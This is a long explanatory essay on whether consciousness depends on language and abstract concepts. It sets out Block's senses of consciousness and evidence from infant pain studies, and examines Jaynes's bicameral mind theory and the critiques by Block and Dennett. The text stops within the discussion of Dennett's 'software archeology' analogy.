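# Does Consciousness Depend on Language and Abstract Thought? Jaynes, Harari and the Evidence

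## What it would mean for consciousness to depend on language

Some thinkers hold that only a creature with language, or with the abstract concepts that language carries, can be conscious. Others hold that language widens what a conscious creature can think about but does not make it conscious. The American psychologist Julian Jaynes argued in 1976 that people learned to be conscious only about 3,000 years ago. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari says that human thinking went through a "Cognitive Revolution" about 70,000 years ago. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "conscious" to mean several different things.

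Children show signs of pain before they learn the word "pain". For *Boo-boos as the building blocks of pain expression* (Noel, Chambers and colleagues, 2018), trained observers watched 52 children aged 12 to 32 months in an indoor play centre and recorded 101 bumps and scrapes, about one per child per hour. They judged the pain by comparing the child's face with a scale of six drawn faces, and noted whether the child held the sore spot, favoured it or slowed down. They could not have relied on asking, because children learn "hurt", "ouch" and "ow" between one and two and a half years of age, according to *Communicating with Youth about Pain*, and the word "pain" later. Most understand "pain" by six, though *Bringing It All Together*, a review of how to measure children's satisfaction with pain treatment, notes that some eleven-year-olds still find the concept difficult.

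Whether a fourteen-month-old with a banged knee is conscious of the pain depends on what "conscious" means. Nearly everyone would agree that the knee hurts. The child can probably also put the pain to use, by guarding the knee or going to a parent. But most people would hesitate to say that the child can reflect that it is in pain, that yesterday's fall was worse and that it always seems to trip on this mat.

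Specialists divide the question in much the same way. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports 247 replies from people attending two consciousness conferences. The survey defined "consciousness" as subjective experience, and 75% of respondents thought newborns are typically conscious, while 9% thought they are not. 49% thought *self*-consciousness begins after the age of six months. These are the opinions of roughly a fifth of the people registered, and they do not settle when either capacity appears. They do show that a person can consistently believe that newborns are conscious but not self-conscious.

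### Senses of "conscious"

The standard vocabulary comes from the American philosopher Ned Block. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept", one word for several concepts that people confuse when they argue. He compared this to Aristotle, who sometimes used "velocity" for average speed and sometimes for speed at an instant, and made mistakes because he did not notice the difference.

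*Phenomenal consciousness* is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when someone feels pain, smells coffee or hears a sound from the left. Block concedes that he cannot give a non-circular definition of the term and can only point to examples.

*Access consciousness* concerns what a creature can do with a mental content. In Block's 1995 definition, a state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in the rational control of speech. Block regards these three conditions as jointly sufficient, but he does not require the one about speech because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. If he had required it, access consciousness would have depended on language by definition, and that would have taught us nothing about minds. Block later revised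 the definition in *Concepts of Consciousness*, replacing "ready for use" with the requirement that the brain actually broadcasts the content for reasoning and action. He again gave the least weight to the ability to report the content.

*Introspective consciousness* is awareness of one's own mental life as one's own. A woman lies awake, goes back over an argument she had that afternoon, wonders whether she spoke out of jealousy and decides to apologise. She is deliberating, reminiscing and telling herself a story in which she is a character. Block has two related but narrower notions. Self-consciousness is having a concept of oneself and being able to think with it. Monitoring-consciousness, in one form, is having a mental state together with the thought that one is in it. In *What the functions of consciousness are*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2025) uses a different scheme, taken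 from the psychologist Endel Tulving, which distinguishes tacit awareness of the present moment, explicit awareness of facts, and awareness of oneself as existing through time. The last is closest to introspective consciousness as defined here.

One of Block's examples illustrates all three senses. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. Block argues that the person experienced the noise before noon but did not use it in reasoning or deliberate action. At noon it becomes available for both, and the person can complain or shut the window. In a second version, the person also realises "I have been hearing that all along", which is a thought about the experience as well as the drill.

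Anyone suspicious of introspection can object that the noise before noon was perhaps not experienced at all, and that memory filled it in. Block grants that introspection does not settle the matter. For the opposite case, he extends a real condition into an imaginary one. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet often guess correctly whether an X or an O is there. Block imagines a patient who could prompt himself and would then just know that there was an X, without any visual experience of it. That would be access without phenomenal consciousness. No such patient seems to exist, and the two kinds of consciousness may always occur together in practice, but the argument here only requires that they be separate questions. A proof that introspection needs language would not show that the toddler feels no pain.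 Block makes the parallel point about animals, that even if dogs and monkeys have no self-consciousness, nobody should deny that they have pains.

### Words, inner speech and concepts

"Language" can also mean two things here. A *public language* is a shared system of words and grammar, spoken, signed or written, which people learn from one another. *Inner speech* is silent talk to oneself. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, describes it as a silent conversation with the self "that many people report", so some fluent speakers may report little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* distinguishes it from private speech, which is talking to oneself aloud, and notes that nearly all research concerns inner speech linked to hearing, although users of sign languages may have a gestural or visual counterpart.

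Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts, which people use to categorise, infer, remember and decide. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, a view that doesn't require a word for each concept. Philosophers disagree about how much a creature must be able to do before it has a concept. Some think it must have language, while others think it only has to tell one sort of thing from another and combine that ability with others. Babies and many animals qualify on this second standard. The hard cases are *abstract concepts*, such as sameness, cause, belief or justice, which nobody can pick out by look or feel alone. For example, a pair of matching cups looks nothing like a pair of matching shoes, and the two pairs share only the relation of sameness between their items.

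People who argue that consciousness depends on language often claim that being conscious requires some abstract concept, perhaps that of a mind or a self, and that nobody can have that concept without language. Either claim could be false even if the other were true. If an animal grasped sameness without words, that would show that one abstract concept does not require language, but not whether consciousness requires concepts. If a person with no inner speech reflected on her life, that would show that such reflection does not require inner speech. She might still have been unable to do it if she had never learned to talk.

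Pain illustrates the difference between having an experience and having a concept of it. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) included notes with its revised 2020 definition of pain. According to one note, individuals learn the concept of pain through their life experiences. According to another, a human or nonhuman animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain. The two notes are consistent only if a creature can be in pain before it has the concept of pain, as the toddler's parents already assume.

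### How strong a dependence

The *prerequisite claim* is that a creature cannot be conscious, in a stated sense, without language or the abstract concepts that depend on it. People make at least three versions of this claim, which differ in strength, and different observations would count against each.

On the **constitutive** version, being conscious in the stated sense partly consists in thinking in language, just as singing a duet partly consists in singing with someone else. Without linguistic thought, there is no consciousness of that kind, at any age or in any century. *Consciousness Self and Language* (2025), an essay on reports of meditative states in which the ordinary self seems to disappear, comes close to this position about the self, but not about experience. It describes the self that chooses and acts as "entirely a product of language", and treats mindful states as consciousness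 without language. The evidence is thin for so strong a thesis, because people who can report on their meditation learned to talk long ago, and may depend on language more than they notice while their inner speech is quiet.

A single clear counterexample would refute the constitutive claim that introspection consists at least partly in linguistic thought. Suppose a stroke destroyed a man's language, both speech and comprehension, but he still planned his week and dwelt on old mistakes. He would be introspecting without linguistic thought. The investigator would have to make sure that he had no inner speech left, because people with aphasia (the loss or impairment of language through brain damage) may retain more language than they can show.

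The **developmental** version is weaker. A child must learn language before becoming conscious in the stated sense, but may no longer need it afterward. The stroke patient is compatible with this version, since he learned to talk as a small boy. A counterexample would be someone who has never had a language, such as an infant who keeps track of its own uncertainty, or a deaf adult who grew up with neither speech nor sign and plainly reflects on his own thoughts.

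On the **historical** version, a species or culture became conscious in the stated sense only after it had language, and because of it. Signs of introspection from before language, or before the particular linguistic change proposed in the theory, would count against this version. Introspection leaves no direct trace, so the signs have to come from artefacts and texts, whose interpretation is open to dispute. Even if consciousness did come after language, that alone would be weak evidence that language caused it. Farming also came after language, and it would take a further argument to show that farming depended on it.

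Anyone who accepts the constitutive claim must also accept the developmental one, because if consciousness consists in using language, a child can't be conscious before acquiring language. An infant who introspected without words would therefore refute both claims, and little of the historical version would remain except its date. The stroke patient refutes only the constitutive claim.

The implications also depend on the sense of "conscious". Applied to phenomenal consciousness, the constitutive claim means that the toddler's knee does not hurt. Descartes reached a similar conclusion about animals by a different argument. As the neuroscientist Christof Koch recalls in Nautilus, he held that a dog howling after a carriage has hit it feels nothing, because it lacks a thinking soul. Philosophers still disagree about whether a theory can overrule our judgement in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia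 of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* contrasts Peter Carruthers, who argued in 1989 that animals lack consciousness and that we ought to set aside our sympathy for them, with John Searle, who thinks our everyday judgement that a dog has feelings outweighs the philosophical doubts. The constitutive claim is much more plausible when applied to introspective consciousness, because it would mean only that the toddler lacks something many people were never sure it had.

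None of these versions implies that language is *sufficient* for consciousness. A people who spoke well but never introspected would therefore be consistent with the claim that language is a prerequisite, and Jaynes believed such peoples had existed. Evidence that children begin to introspect some years after they begin to talk would also fit the claim without proving it.

### What silence is worth

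Most of what scientists know about experience rests, directly or indirectly, on what people tell them. LeDoux calls verbal self-report the best measure of consciousness, with good reason. People can respond with or without words to things they are conscious of, but only without words to things they are not conscious of, so verbal reports distinguish the two. He adds that this makes consciousness hard to verify where there is no language, but does not make language necessary for consciousness.

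How much a missing report should lower our confidence that a creature is having an experience depends on the probability of silence if it is having the experience, divided by the probability of silence if it is not. Suppose a waking adult, asked directly, would fail to mention a bright light only one time in twenty if she saw it, and would never mention one she had not seen. The ratio is 0.05, so her silence divides the odds that she saw the light by 20. A newborn cannot report an experience, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the baby's silence is not evidence either way.

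*All animals are conscious in their own way* summarises a proposal by Bayne and colleagues to grade tests for consciousness by, among other things, their sensitivity, or how reliably conscious creatures pass them. Verbal report has high sensitivity among talkative adults but none among infants who cannot yet talk. Even in adults, failing to report something is most directly evidence about access. The person in Block's example would not have mentioned the drill at five to twelve, and Block says he is not assuming "if you don't say it you haven't got it".

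Doctors have made this mistake with serious consequences. According to *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015), early researchers saw only reflexes in infants and concluded that the cortex did not process pain. Babies could not describe what they felt, and the doubt persisted. In the 1980s, surgeons routinely operated on infants with drugs that paralysed them but without adequate pain relief. Goksan and colleagues scanned ten newborns and ten adults while pricking their feet. Eighteen of the 20 brain regions that responded in adults also responded in the babies. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which the researchers connect with emotional significance and evaluation.

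That is indirect evidence of experience without a report. Goksan and colleagues themselves call inferences about the subjective experience of pain "highly speculative", and a brain region that is active in pain may be active in other states too. A baby's pain may also differ from an adult's. Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025), in *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, compared resting brain scans from 372 newborns with those of adults and concluded that the pathways for the sensory side of pain mature before those for its emotional and evaluative sides. Behaviour is an imperfect measure of pain too. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* points out that some infants score high on pain scales during a nappy change.

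Researchers therefore have to combine several imperfect signs of consciousness, including similarity to ourselves. *When philosophical nuance matters* argues that if an attentive, waking person looks at a clear picture, we can infer, without asking her or measuring anything, that she sees it, because we know that we would. This inference relies on her brain being like ours, so it is weaker for brains less like ours. Researchers cannot accept verbal report as the only proof of consciousness and then test whether consciousness requires language, because they would find consciousness only in speakers, even if others were conscious too.

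The popular debate usually begins with Jaynes and Harari, who answer different questions. Jaynes uses "consciousness" to mean roughly introspective consciousness. His claim is historical, but it is also developmental, because each child has to learn the skill again. He did not deny that earlier people could see, learn and talk. Harari's "Cognitive Revolution" is a change in how people thought and communicated, which he credits with large-scale cooperation. Evidence for that change is not in itself evidence that anyone had begun to introspect, or had ever failed to.

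## Jaynes's theory of how language produced consciousness

In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, Jaynes (1976) describes how he first looked for consciousness in plants and animals. More than a thousand times, he flashed a bright light at a mimosa and then touched the base of a leaf to make it droop, but the light alone never came to have the same effect. He then tested single-celled paramecia in a tiny T-shaped maze, followed by worms, fish and reptiles, which did learn. Like many psychologists before him, he assumed that an animal that could learn must be conscious. After several years he decided that this made no sense, because people who introspect do not find themselves watching their own learning. He began to look for the origin of consciousness in human history instead. *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, a lecture Jaynes gave in 1983 and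 published in *Canadian Psychology* in 1986, presents a shorter version of the theory, divided into four ideas.

By "consciousness" Jaynes means introspecting, reminiscing, imagining and planning in what seems to be an inner space. This is narrower than the subject he opens the book with, when he asks how an inner life of colours, smells, toothaches and tickles could have evolved. His theory addresses how people came to think about a toothache, but doesn't explain the pain itself.

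### What consciousness is not

In the first chapter of the book, Jaynes separates consciousness from the many activities that can happen without it. He uses "reactivity" for all the ways behaviour takes account of a stimulus. A man sitting against a tree reacts to the trunk, the ground and his own posture, but is rarely conscious of them. A pianist reads two lines of notes at once and assigns ten fingers to them while thinking about the person turning the pages. Jaynes argues that we believe consciousness accompanies everything we do because we can't be conscious of the times when we are not conscious. Similarly, someone searching a dark room with a torch could never find an unlit object, because the torch would light whatever she pointed it at.

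Jaynes also separates consciousness from perception. If perceiving required consciousness, he says, white blood cells would be conscious, because they sense bacteria and devour them. This shows at most that something can react to its surroundings without being conscious. A dog that sees a ball may still have a visual experience, and people who believe that dogs have experiences do not usually infer it just from the fact that dogs react to things.

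His evidence about learning is better. In one standard procedure, an experimenter shows a person a light and immediately blows a puff of air at the eye. After about ten repetitions, the person starts to blink at the light alone. Jaynes reports that people don't notice this learning, and that trying to help by blinking on purpose prevents it. In a 1959 experiment by Hefferline, Keenan and Harford, people listened to music that an unpleasant noise kept interrupting. Whenever a thumb muscle twitched, too slightly for the person to feel, the apparatus silenced or postponed the noise for 15 seconds. Everyone's thumb began to twitch more often, but nobody knew they were learning to turn off the noise. In other experiments, a listener murmured "good" after each plural noun, which led people to say more of them. Jaynes admits in a note that psychologists disagree about whether the speakers had noticed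 the connection.

Jaynes also thinks that concepts do not require consciousness. He defines a concept as a class of things that call for the same behaviour, so a bee has a concept of a flower. He therefore agrees with those who think creatures without language can have concepts. He makes an exception for abstract concepts, such as force or law, which he thinks people built from metaphors.

Jaynes cites an experiment that Karl Marbe carried out at Würzburg in 1901 as evidence that even reasoning can go on without consciousness. Marbe asked experienced introspective psychologists to lift two small weights that looked alike and put the heavier one in front of him. They could describe the feel of the weights on their fingers, and they knew which one was heavier, but they could not find any conscious act of judging.

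Perhaps the judging was conscious but so quick that they forgot it. Henry Watt tested this a few years later by showing people nouns on cards and asking for a related word of a particular kind. For "oak", the answer might be "tree" if the task was to name a larger category, or "acorn" if it was to name a part. Watt divided each trial into four periods (the instruction, the sight of the card, the search for a word and the reply) and had the participants report on one period at a time. They found nothing to report about the search. Jaynes concludes that a person consciously sets up a problem and the nervous system then solves it automatically. He calls the set-up a "struction", to suggest both instruction and construction. If someone sees a 6 beside a 2, the number that comes to mind is 8, 4 or 3, depending on whether she has set herself to add, subtract or divide.

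Jaynes compares Marbe's result to the Michelson–Morley experiment, which he credits with proving that the ether of nineteenth-century physics did not exist. Marbe's result supports a more modest conclusion, that people cannot observe the process by which they reach a simple judgement. Marbe's observers still understood the instruction, felt the weights and knew the answer, and on Jaynes's own account consciousness had prepared the task. Jaynes wants to show that there could once have been people who spoke, reasoned and solved problems but were never conscious at all. Even if people can do any one of these things without consciousness, it does not follow that they could do all of them without ever being conscious. Jaynes claims only that such people are possible, and warns that readers who do not accept this will find the rest of the book unconvincing.

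### "I see the solution"

Jaynes begins his account of what consciousness is with the way people talk about their minds. He claims that every word for a mental event began as a word for something in the physical world. People say they see a point, grasp an argument, approach a problem from another angle or keep a worry at the back of their minds. "Comprehend" comes from a Latin verb meaning "to seize".

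Jaynes divides a metaphor into four parts to explain how such words could do more than describe. The *metaphrand* is the thing a speaker wants to describe, and the *metaphier* is the more familiar thing she compares it to. He modelled these names on "multiplicand" and "multiplier". The *paraphiers* are the associations that the familiar thing brings with it, and the *paraphrands* are those associations once listeners carry them over to the thing described. One of his examples is snow that blankets the ground.

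| Part of the metaphor | "Snow blankets the ground" | "I see the solution" |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphrand | The complete, even way snow covers the ground | Arriving at the solution |
| Metaphier | A blanket on a bed | Seeing with the eyes |
| Paraphiers | Warmth, protection, sleep until waking | A space to look into, with objects in it |
| Paraphrands | The earth asleep and protected until spring | An inner space in which one "sees" ideas |

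In the lecture, Jaynes imagines someone in the distant past who has just worked out how to do a task. Working it out needed no consciousness, for the same reason that Marbe's observers needed none to judge the weights. The person has no word for what has happened, so borrows one from vision and exclaims "I see it!" The things people see are located in space, so as speakers repeat the metaphor, they start to treat solving a problem as looking around in a space of its own. Jaynes calls this space *mind-space* and regards it as the primary feature of consciousness. It has no physical location. Most people today imagine it behind their eyes, but writings attributed to Aristotle put thought in and just above the heart.

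Once people have a mind-space, they can add to it. A speaker who talks of "seeing" an answer can go on to say that it is hidden, or that something stands in front of it, and each new expression brings its own associations. People can also use mind-space to guide what they do. Jaynes compares it to a map, which a surveyor draws from knowledge of the land and a traveller uses to cross land they don't know. In the same way, people built mind-space out of familiar physical actions and now use it to think about actions they have not yet taken.

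The history of words gives Jaynes good grounds for saying that much of our talk about minds grew out of talk about bodies. It is harder to show that this talk produced the inner space, because it might only have given people a way to describe something they were already doing. Calling snow a blanket, for example, does not make it warm. Jaynes could answer that mind-space, unlike snow, exists only in so far as people imagine it, and he says that its reality is "of the same order as mathematics". Even so, the person who first exclaimed "I see it!" must have registered that something had happened. If that person was noticing their own mental state, introspection came before the metaphor. If they were merely reacting, like a dog that gets excited when it finally opens a door, the theory survives. Jaynes says in the book that he is offering a sketch to make the idea plausible, not yet a real theory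 of how consciousness arose.

### The analog "I", stories and time

In Jaynes's theory, the *analog "I"* does the "seeing" in mind-space. It is the imagined counterpart of the physical "I", the body that can walk about and look at things. Jaynes gives the example of a walker at a fork in a wood who knows that both paths lead to her destination but that one is longer. She can send her analog "I" down the longer path to judge whether its views and ponds are worth the extra time. She may also imagine seeing herself from outside, kneeling to drink at a brook. Jaynes calls this imagined figure the metaphor "me". The analog "I" has no character or history. Jaynes uses "the self" to mean a person's idea of who she is, which develops later and which the analog "I" can look at.

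*Narratization* means fitting events into a story. Jaynes says conscious people do this constantly, with their own lives and with whatever they come across. If they hear a child crying in the street, for example, they picture a lost child and a searching parent. They also narratize when they explain their own behaviour, whether or not the explanation is true, as when a thief blames his theft on poverty. The woman in the previous section who lay awake over an argument was narratizing too.

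A story needs a before and an after, and Jaynes thinks that people can be conscious of these only by laying time out in space. Many people, when asked to think of the last hundred years, picture the years in a row, probably from left to right, although time has no left or right. He calls this *spatialized time* and insists that nobody can consciously think of time in any other way. His evidence is what readers notice when they try to think about time. But earlier in the same book he argues that people often invent what they report about their own thinking. Readers who picture a row of years show that people can think about time this way, but they may not be good judges of whether it is the only way.

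Jaynes also names other features of consciousness. In *excerption*, a person thinks of something by picturing one part of it, such as a clown or a trapeze artist for a circus. In *conciliation*, she fits separate images together. Most people who try to imagine a mountain meadow and a tower put the tower in the meadow, but they tend to imagine a meadow and an ocean one after the other. He says all these features copy something that people first did with their bodies.

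Whether such thinking has to be in words matters for the prerequisite claim. Jaynes holds that mental vocabulary built mind-space, so nobody could have acquired mind-space without language. But the walker at the fork pictures a path rather than describing it, and in the lecture Jaynes allows narratization to be perceptual, bodily or musical as well as verbal. His theory is therefore easiest to read as a developmental and historical claim, and on that reading the stroke patient in the previous section would not count against it.

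### The bicameral mind

If people needed language before they could be conscious, there must have been a time when they talked but did not introspect. Jaynes thinks this period lasted until well after the first cities. His first evidence is the *Iliad*. In his reading of its oldest parts, gods start the action and nobody stops to think. He calls the mentality of this period the *bicameral mind*, after a legislature with two chambers. He thinks one part of the mind made decisions and the other carried them out, and that neither was conscious.

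In Jaynes's account, bicameral man could rely on habit most of the time. Jaynes compares him to a driver who handles a car perfectly well while thinking about something else, except that bicameral man had no such other thoughts. If a tyre goes flat, a modern driver turns her attention to the problem and imagines what she could do, whereas bicameral man would have had to wait for a voice to tell him. The voice drew on everything he had learned, including the commands of parents and rulers. He heard it as plainly as if someone were standing next to him, and he took it for a god.

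Jaynes proposes that stress, particularly the stress of having to decide, brought on the voice. He cites experiments in which rats developed ulcers if they had to cross an electrified grid whenever they wanted food or water, but not if they only received shocks. He suggests that only severe distress produces voices in most people today, whereas in bicameral people any choice that habit could not settle was enough. The experiments may show that conflict is stressful, but we can't infer from them how much stress it took to make a Bronze Age farmer hear a god. Jaynes assumes that the threshold was much lower than it is now.

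Jaynes gives two explanations of why bicameral people obeyed the voices they heard. One is that sound is hard to escape, since a listener cannot push it away or turn his back on it. The other, from the lecture, is that they had no mind-space in which to question an order or picture themselves refusing it. The second fits his theory better. He notes in the book that some patients who hear voices today learn to stand back from them, as one would expect if they have the mind-space that bicameral people lacked.

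Jaynes thinks that hallucinated speech evolved along with language and at first helped people keep at long tasks, but later took on a political function. From about 9000 BC, as farming began in the Near East, communities grew too large for a chief to direct everyone in person. If his subjects hallucinated his commands, he did not have to be there. Later societies attributed the voices to gods and set up idols, which helped people hear them. Jaynes describes the head of a Mesopotamian state as a wooden statue in a great hall, with the king as its chief steward, and he believes that each person also had a personal god. He compares some of these societies to insect colonies, with the voices serving the same function as the queen's chemical signals.

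This would explain how orders reached people who were out of earshot. Messengers, custom and fear of punishment would explain it too, without requiring thousands of people to have matching hallucinations. Jaynes recognises this difficulty and says that bicameral societies had to be rigid hierarchies in which everyone had learned the same expectations. He adds that they ran smoothly only while nothing went badly wrong.

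### The breakdown

In the lecture, Jaynes gives several causes for the end of this arrangement. Successful farming led to overpopulation and more complicated societies, until the voices no longer agreed. Natural disasters, above all the eruption of the Aegean volcano Thera and the wave that followed, destroyed or uprooted whole peoples. The survivors migrated to other countries, where different gods ruled. Writing also weakened the voices, because a person can turn away from a written command but not from a hallucinated one.

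None of these causes dates the breakdown very firmly. Jaynes dates the beginning of writing to around 3000 BC, but the breakdown in Mesopotamia to about 1400 BC. He particularly emphasizes the extensive use of writing under Hammurabi, but Hammurabi ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, more than three hundred years before the breakdown. Jaynes also believes that the bicameral mind broke down in Egypt after the Old Kingdom and again after the Middle Kingdom, and that the Maya lost and recovered it repeatedly. If so, he needs to explain whether the Egyptians became conscious and then stopped being conscious between breakdowns, or whether a people could lose its voices without becoming conscious.

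According to Jaynes, when people could no longer hear the gods, they looked for other ways to learn what the gods wanted. They threw lots, studied the patterns of oil on water and inspected the organs of sacrificed animals. He calls this a kind of proto-consciousness. Over the following centuries, people learned to make decisions for themselves in a mind-space built from metaphors. He dates the whole change to between 1400 and 600 BC and ends it with the Athenian statesman Solon, whom he considers the first person to talk about the mind much as we do.

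This late date depends on the bicameral mind having existed, because metaphor alone cannot explain it. Jaynes thinks that language is up to 50,000 years old and grew by metaphor from the start, so people had the means to become conscious long before 1400 BC. But on his theory, they had no need for an inner space in which to make decisions as long as voices made the decisions for them.

### Four ideas that can fail separately

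At the end of the lecture, Jaynes sorts the theory into four ideas and suggests how to study each one:

1. Consciousness arises from language, through metaphor and analogy. Researchers can study this in children who are learning to be conscious.
2. Before people were conscious, they had bicameral minds. The evidence is in ancient texts and, indirectly, in schizophrenia.
3. Consciousness followed the bicameral mind, between about 1400 and 600 BC. Artefacts and texts can test this.
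4. In the bicameral mind, the right hemisphere of the brain spoke to the left. Differences between the hemispheres today bear on this.

Jaynes says the brain model is "not at all a necessary part" of the theory. He chose it because it was the simplest proposal, and meant to replace it with a more complicated one if it failed. Evidence that the voices came from elsewhere in the brain would not affect the other three ideas.

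Jaynes's claim about language could also be true even if his other claims are false. Perhaps every child learns to introspect through metaphor, and people have been teaching their children to do it for 50,000 years without hallucinating gods who gave them orders. In that case there was no bicameral mind, and consciousness could not have come after it. Alternatively, ancient people might have obeyed hallucinated voices and still been able to introspect, as many people who hear voices today can. And if introspection does not require language at all, a change around 1000 BC could still have happened, but Jaynes's explanation of what changed would be wrong.

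Because Jaynes's theory combines several separate ideas, no single discovery is likely to settle whether he was right, and support for one idea does not carry over to the rest. For example, evidence that healthy people often hear voices makes it more credible that ancient people heard them, but it does not help show whether metaphors create a mind-space.

### The strong and weak forms

Jaynes considers a weaker version of his theory, in which people became conscious soon after they began to speak, or at particular times and places, but kept hearing the voices until these died out around 1000 BC. A culture as advanced as Sumer is a challenge to the strong version, and he admits that the weaker one would explain it more easily.

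Jaynes rejects the weak form all the same, chiefly because it is "almost unfalsifiable". A Sumerian tablet from 2500 BC whose author plainly reflected on his own motives would contradict the strong form. It would be compatible with the weak form, because the author could have been one of the people who were already conscious, but a tablet with no trace of introspection would fit equally well. Jaynes adds that the strong form explains more about the period of transition, and that people would have had no use for consciousness while the voices were still deciding for them.

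These are good reasons to test the strong form first, but they are not evidence that the weak form is false. A historical change may have happened even if it left too few traces to date. The weak form can also be tested, because it still claims that consciousness comes from language, and evidence from infants or adults without language could count against that. The strong form is also harder to refute than Jaynes suggests. He treats introspective passages in the *Iliad* as later additions, and he says that his dates may need adjusting. If defenders may dismiss every conflicting text as late, or move the date to fit it, the strong form becomes almost as hard to refute as the weak one.

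### The theory fifty years on

Present advocates defend a version close to the strong form. In *Homer's Greeks had no inner life*, published in November 2026 for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the cultural theorist Brian McVeigh wrote that people had bicameral minds until about three thousand years ago, "with some geographic variation". In his account, growing populations and social complexity caused the bicameral mind to break down in the late second millennium BC, and languages then developed metaphorical "mind words", with which people acquired a new mentality. He calls consciousness in this sense a learned cultural innovation, distinct from sensation, thinking or being awake, so his title does not mean that Homer's Greeks lacked sensation.

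Unlike Jaynes, McVeigh includes the two hemispheres in his basic description of the bicameral mind, with the right sending commands to the left, so readers who know the theory only from him could easily think it depends on the brain model. He also favors the theory because it would explain so much, from the origin of religion, divination and monumental tombs to hypnosis and children's imaginary companions. This breadth supports the theory only if it explains each item better than its rivals do, and most of these things have other explanations that do not involve a change in human consciousness.

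The Julian Jaynes Society, which McVeigh advises, lists a rival interpretation beside most of the evidence in its *Summary of Evidence for the Bicameral Mind Theory*. The theory's supporters take early burials with food and tools as a sign that the living still heard the dead speak. They also take the lack of words for consciousness in the older parts of the *Iliad* as a sign that people of the time were not conscious. The Society notes the obvious objection to the second argument, that people can be conscious without having a word for it.

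## Can a concept bring consciousness into existence?

The objection that people can be conscious without a word for consciousness is almost as old as Jaynes's book. *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?* (Block, 1977) made a version of it in the *Boston Globe*. Block thought that by "consciousness" Jaynes mostly meant the ability to think, plan, want, hope and deceive, but he pointed out that chimpanzees plan and deceive. One chimpanzee had two sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside the cage. It tried one, gave up, then suddenly joined the two and pulled the banana in. Others fill their mouths with water, coax a keeper they dislike to come closer, and spit. If Jaynes were right, Block wrote, most zoos would contain creatures "higher on the consciousness hierarchy than Homer and Hammurabi".

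Characters in the ancient texts scheme as well. Patroclus disguises himself as Achilles to frighten the Trojans, and the Greeks promise a Trojan spy that he will be safe, get military secrets from him and then kill him. Jaynes would say that voices told them what to do. Block imagines Odysseus obeying a hallucinated voice that tells him to build a hollow horse, fill it with soldiers and pretend to sail away. He argues that Odysseus is still planning and deceiving, though in an odd way, because the voice can only be his own.

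The chimpanzee with the sticks is weak evidence against Jaynes, who thinks that animals and people routinely solve problems without consciousness. The deceptions are harder for him to explain, because he counts the survival value of deceit among the causes of consciousness. If Homer's warriors could already deceive their enemies, deceit did not require a mind-space. He could answer that a quick ruse requires less mental ability than a pretence kept up for years. He could also discount the horse because it comes from the *Odyssey*, and he thinks the Greeks were becoming conscious by then. That second reply would not cover the disguise and the murdered spy, which are in the *Iliad*.

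Block also offers a simpler explanation of the texts, which is that the ancients may have thought much as we do but had a false theory about it, believing that gods gave them orders when they were deciding for themselves. When Agamemnon blames Zeus for his theft of Achilles's captive, he may be wrong about his own mind, as modern people often are. Block still finds a "grain of truth" in Jaynes, since a theory of the mind can change how people think. People who believed they were tools of the gods may have been less introspective, just as Freud's ideas may have made us more introspective than our grandparents. But that would change how often people introspected, while Jaynes's theory requires a time when they could not introspect.

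### Gravity, baseball and money

Block made this criticism more precise in a second review, in 1981. Even if Jaynes had his history right, he would have shown when the *concept* of consciousness arrived, not when consciousness did. Things fell to the ground long before Newton had a concept of gravity. Philosophers call this kind of mistake a use–mention error, which is confusing a thing with the word for it, such as the city of Chicago with the name "Chicago".

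The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1986), in *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology*, replied that some things can't exist before their concepts. His main example is morality. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined people living in a state of nature, and held that right and wrong began when they made a covenant with one another. Dennett rejects the objection that people did evil things before then and merely lacked the concept. He argues that lions cause pain when they kill wildebeest, but there is no right or wrong in their world, because right and wrong depend partly on creatures having those concepts. In the same way, nobody could play baseball or spend money before anyone had those concepts. Dennett takes Jaynes to be saying, roughly, that "you can't have consciousness until you have the concept of consciousness", though he adds that the actual theory is subtler.

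This answers the charge that Jaynes simply blundered, but it does not show that consciousness depends on a concept, as baseball does and gravity does not. Dennett's examples also differ in who must have the concept. A newborn can inherit a fortune, because money requires only that *someone* has the concept of it. If consciousness were like money, a baby could be conscious because her parents had the concept. Jaynes's theory requires each person to acquire the concept, so baseball is the better comparison.

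Jaynes went further than Dennett. In the afterword to the 1990 edition of his book, he wrote that he was not confusing consciousness with its concept but "fusing them", because they are the same, as he thought baseball and the concept of baseball are. That can't be right even for baseball, because people in a country with no bats could learn all the rules without ever playing. The defensible claim is that consciousness *depends* on a concept.

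### Software archeology

If having a concept required consciousness, nobody could have acquired the concept that first made them conscious. Dennett therefore thinks the book's most important claim is that creatures can have concepts unconsciously, as Jaynes's bee has a concept of a flower. He offers to call these "schmoncepts" for anyone who objects to the word "concepts". Engineers already talk this way when they say a robot has a concept of an obstacle, meaning that its program lets it recognise various things as obstacles.

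Dennett compares the change Jaynes describes to the invention of the programming language LISP, which let programmers make the same computers do new things without changing their circuits. Similarly, people's brains may be just as they were 3,000 years ago, while new concepts have reorganised what those brains do. This explains how a large mental change could happen too fast for biological evolution. It also explains why the evidence is so poor. Concepts, like software, leave no fossils, so archaeologists have to infer them from "printouts" such as texts, figurines and broken pots.

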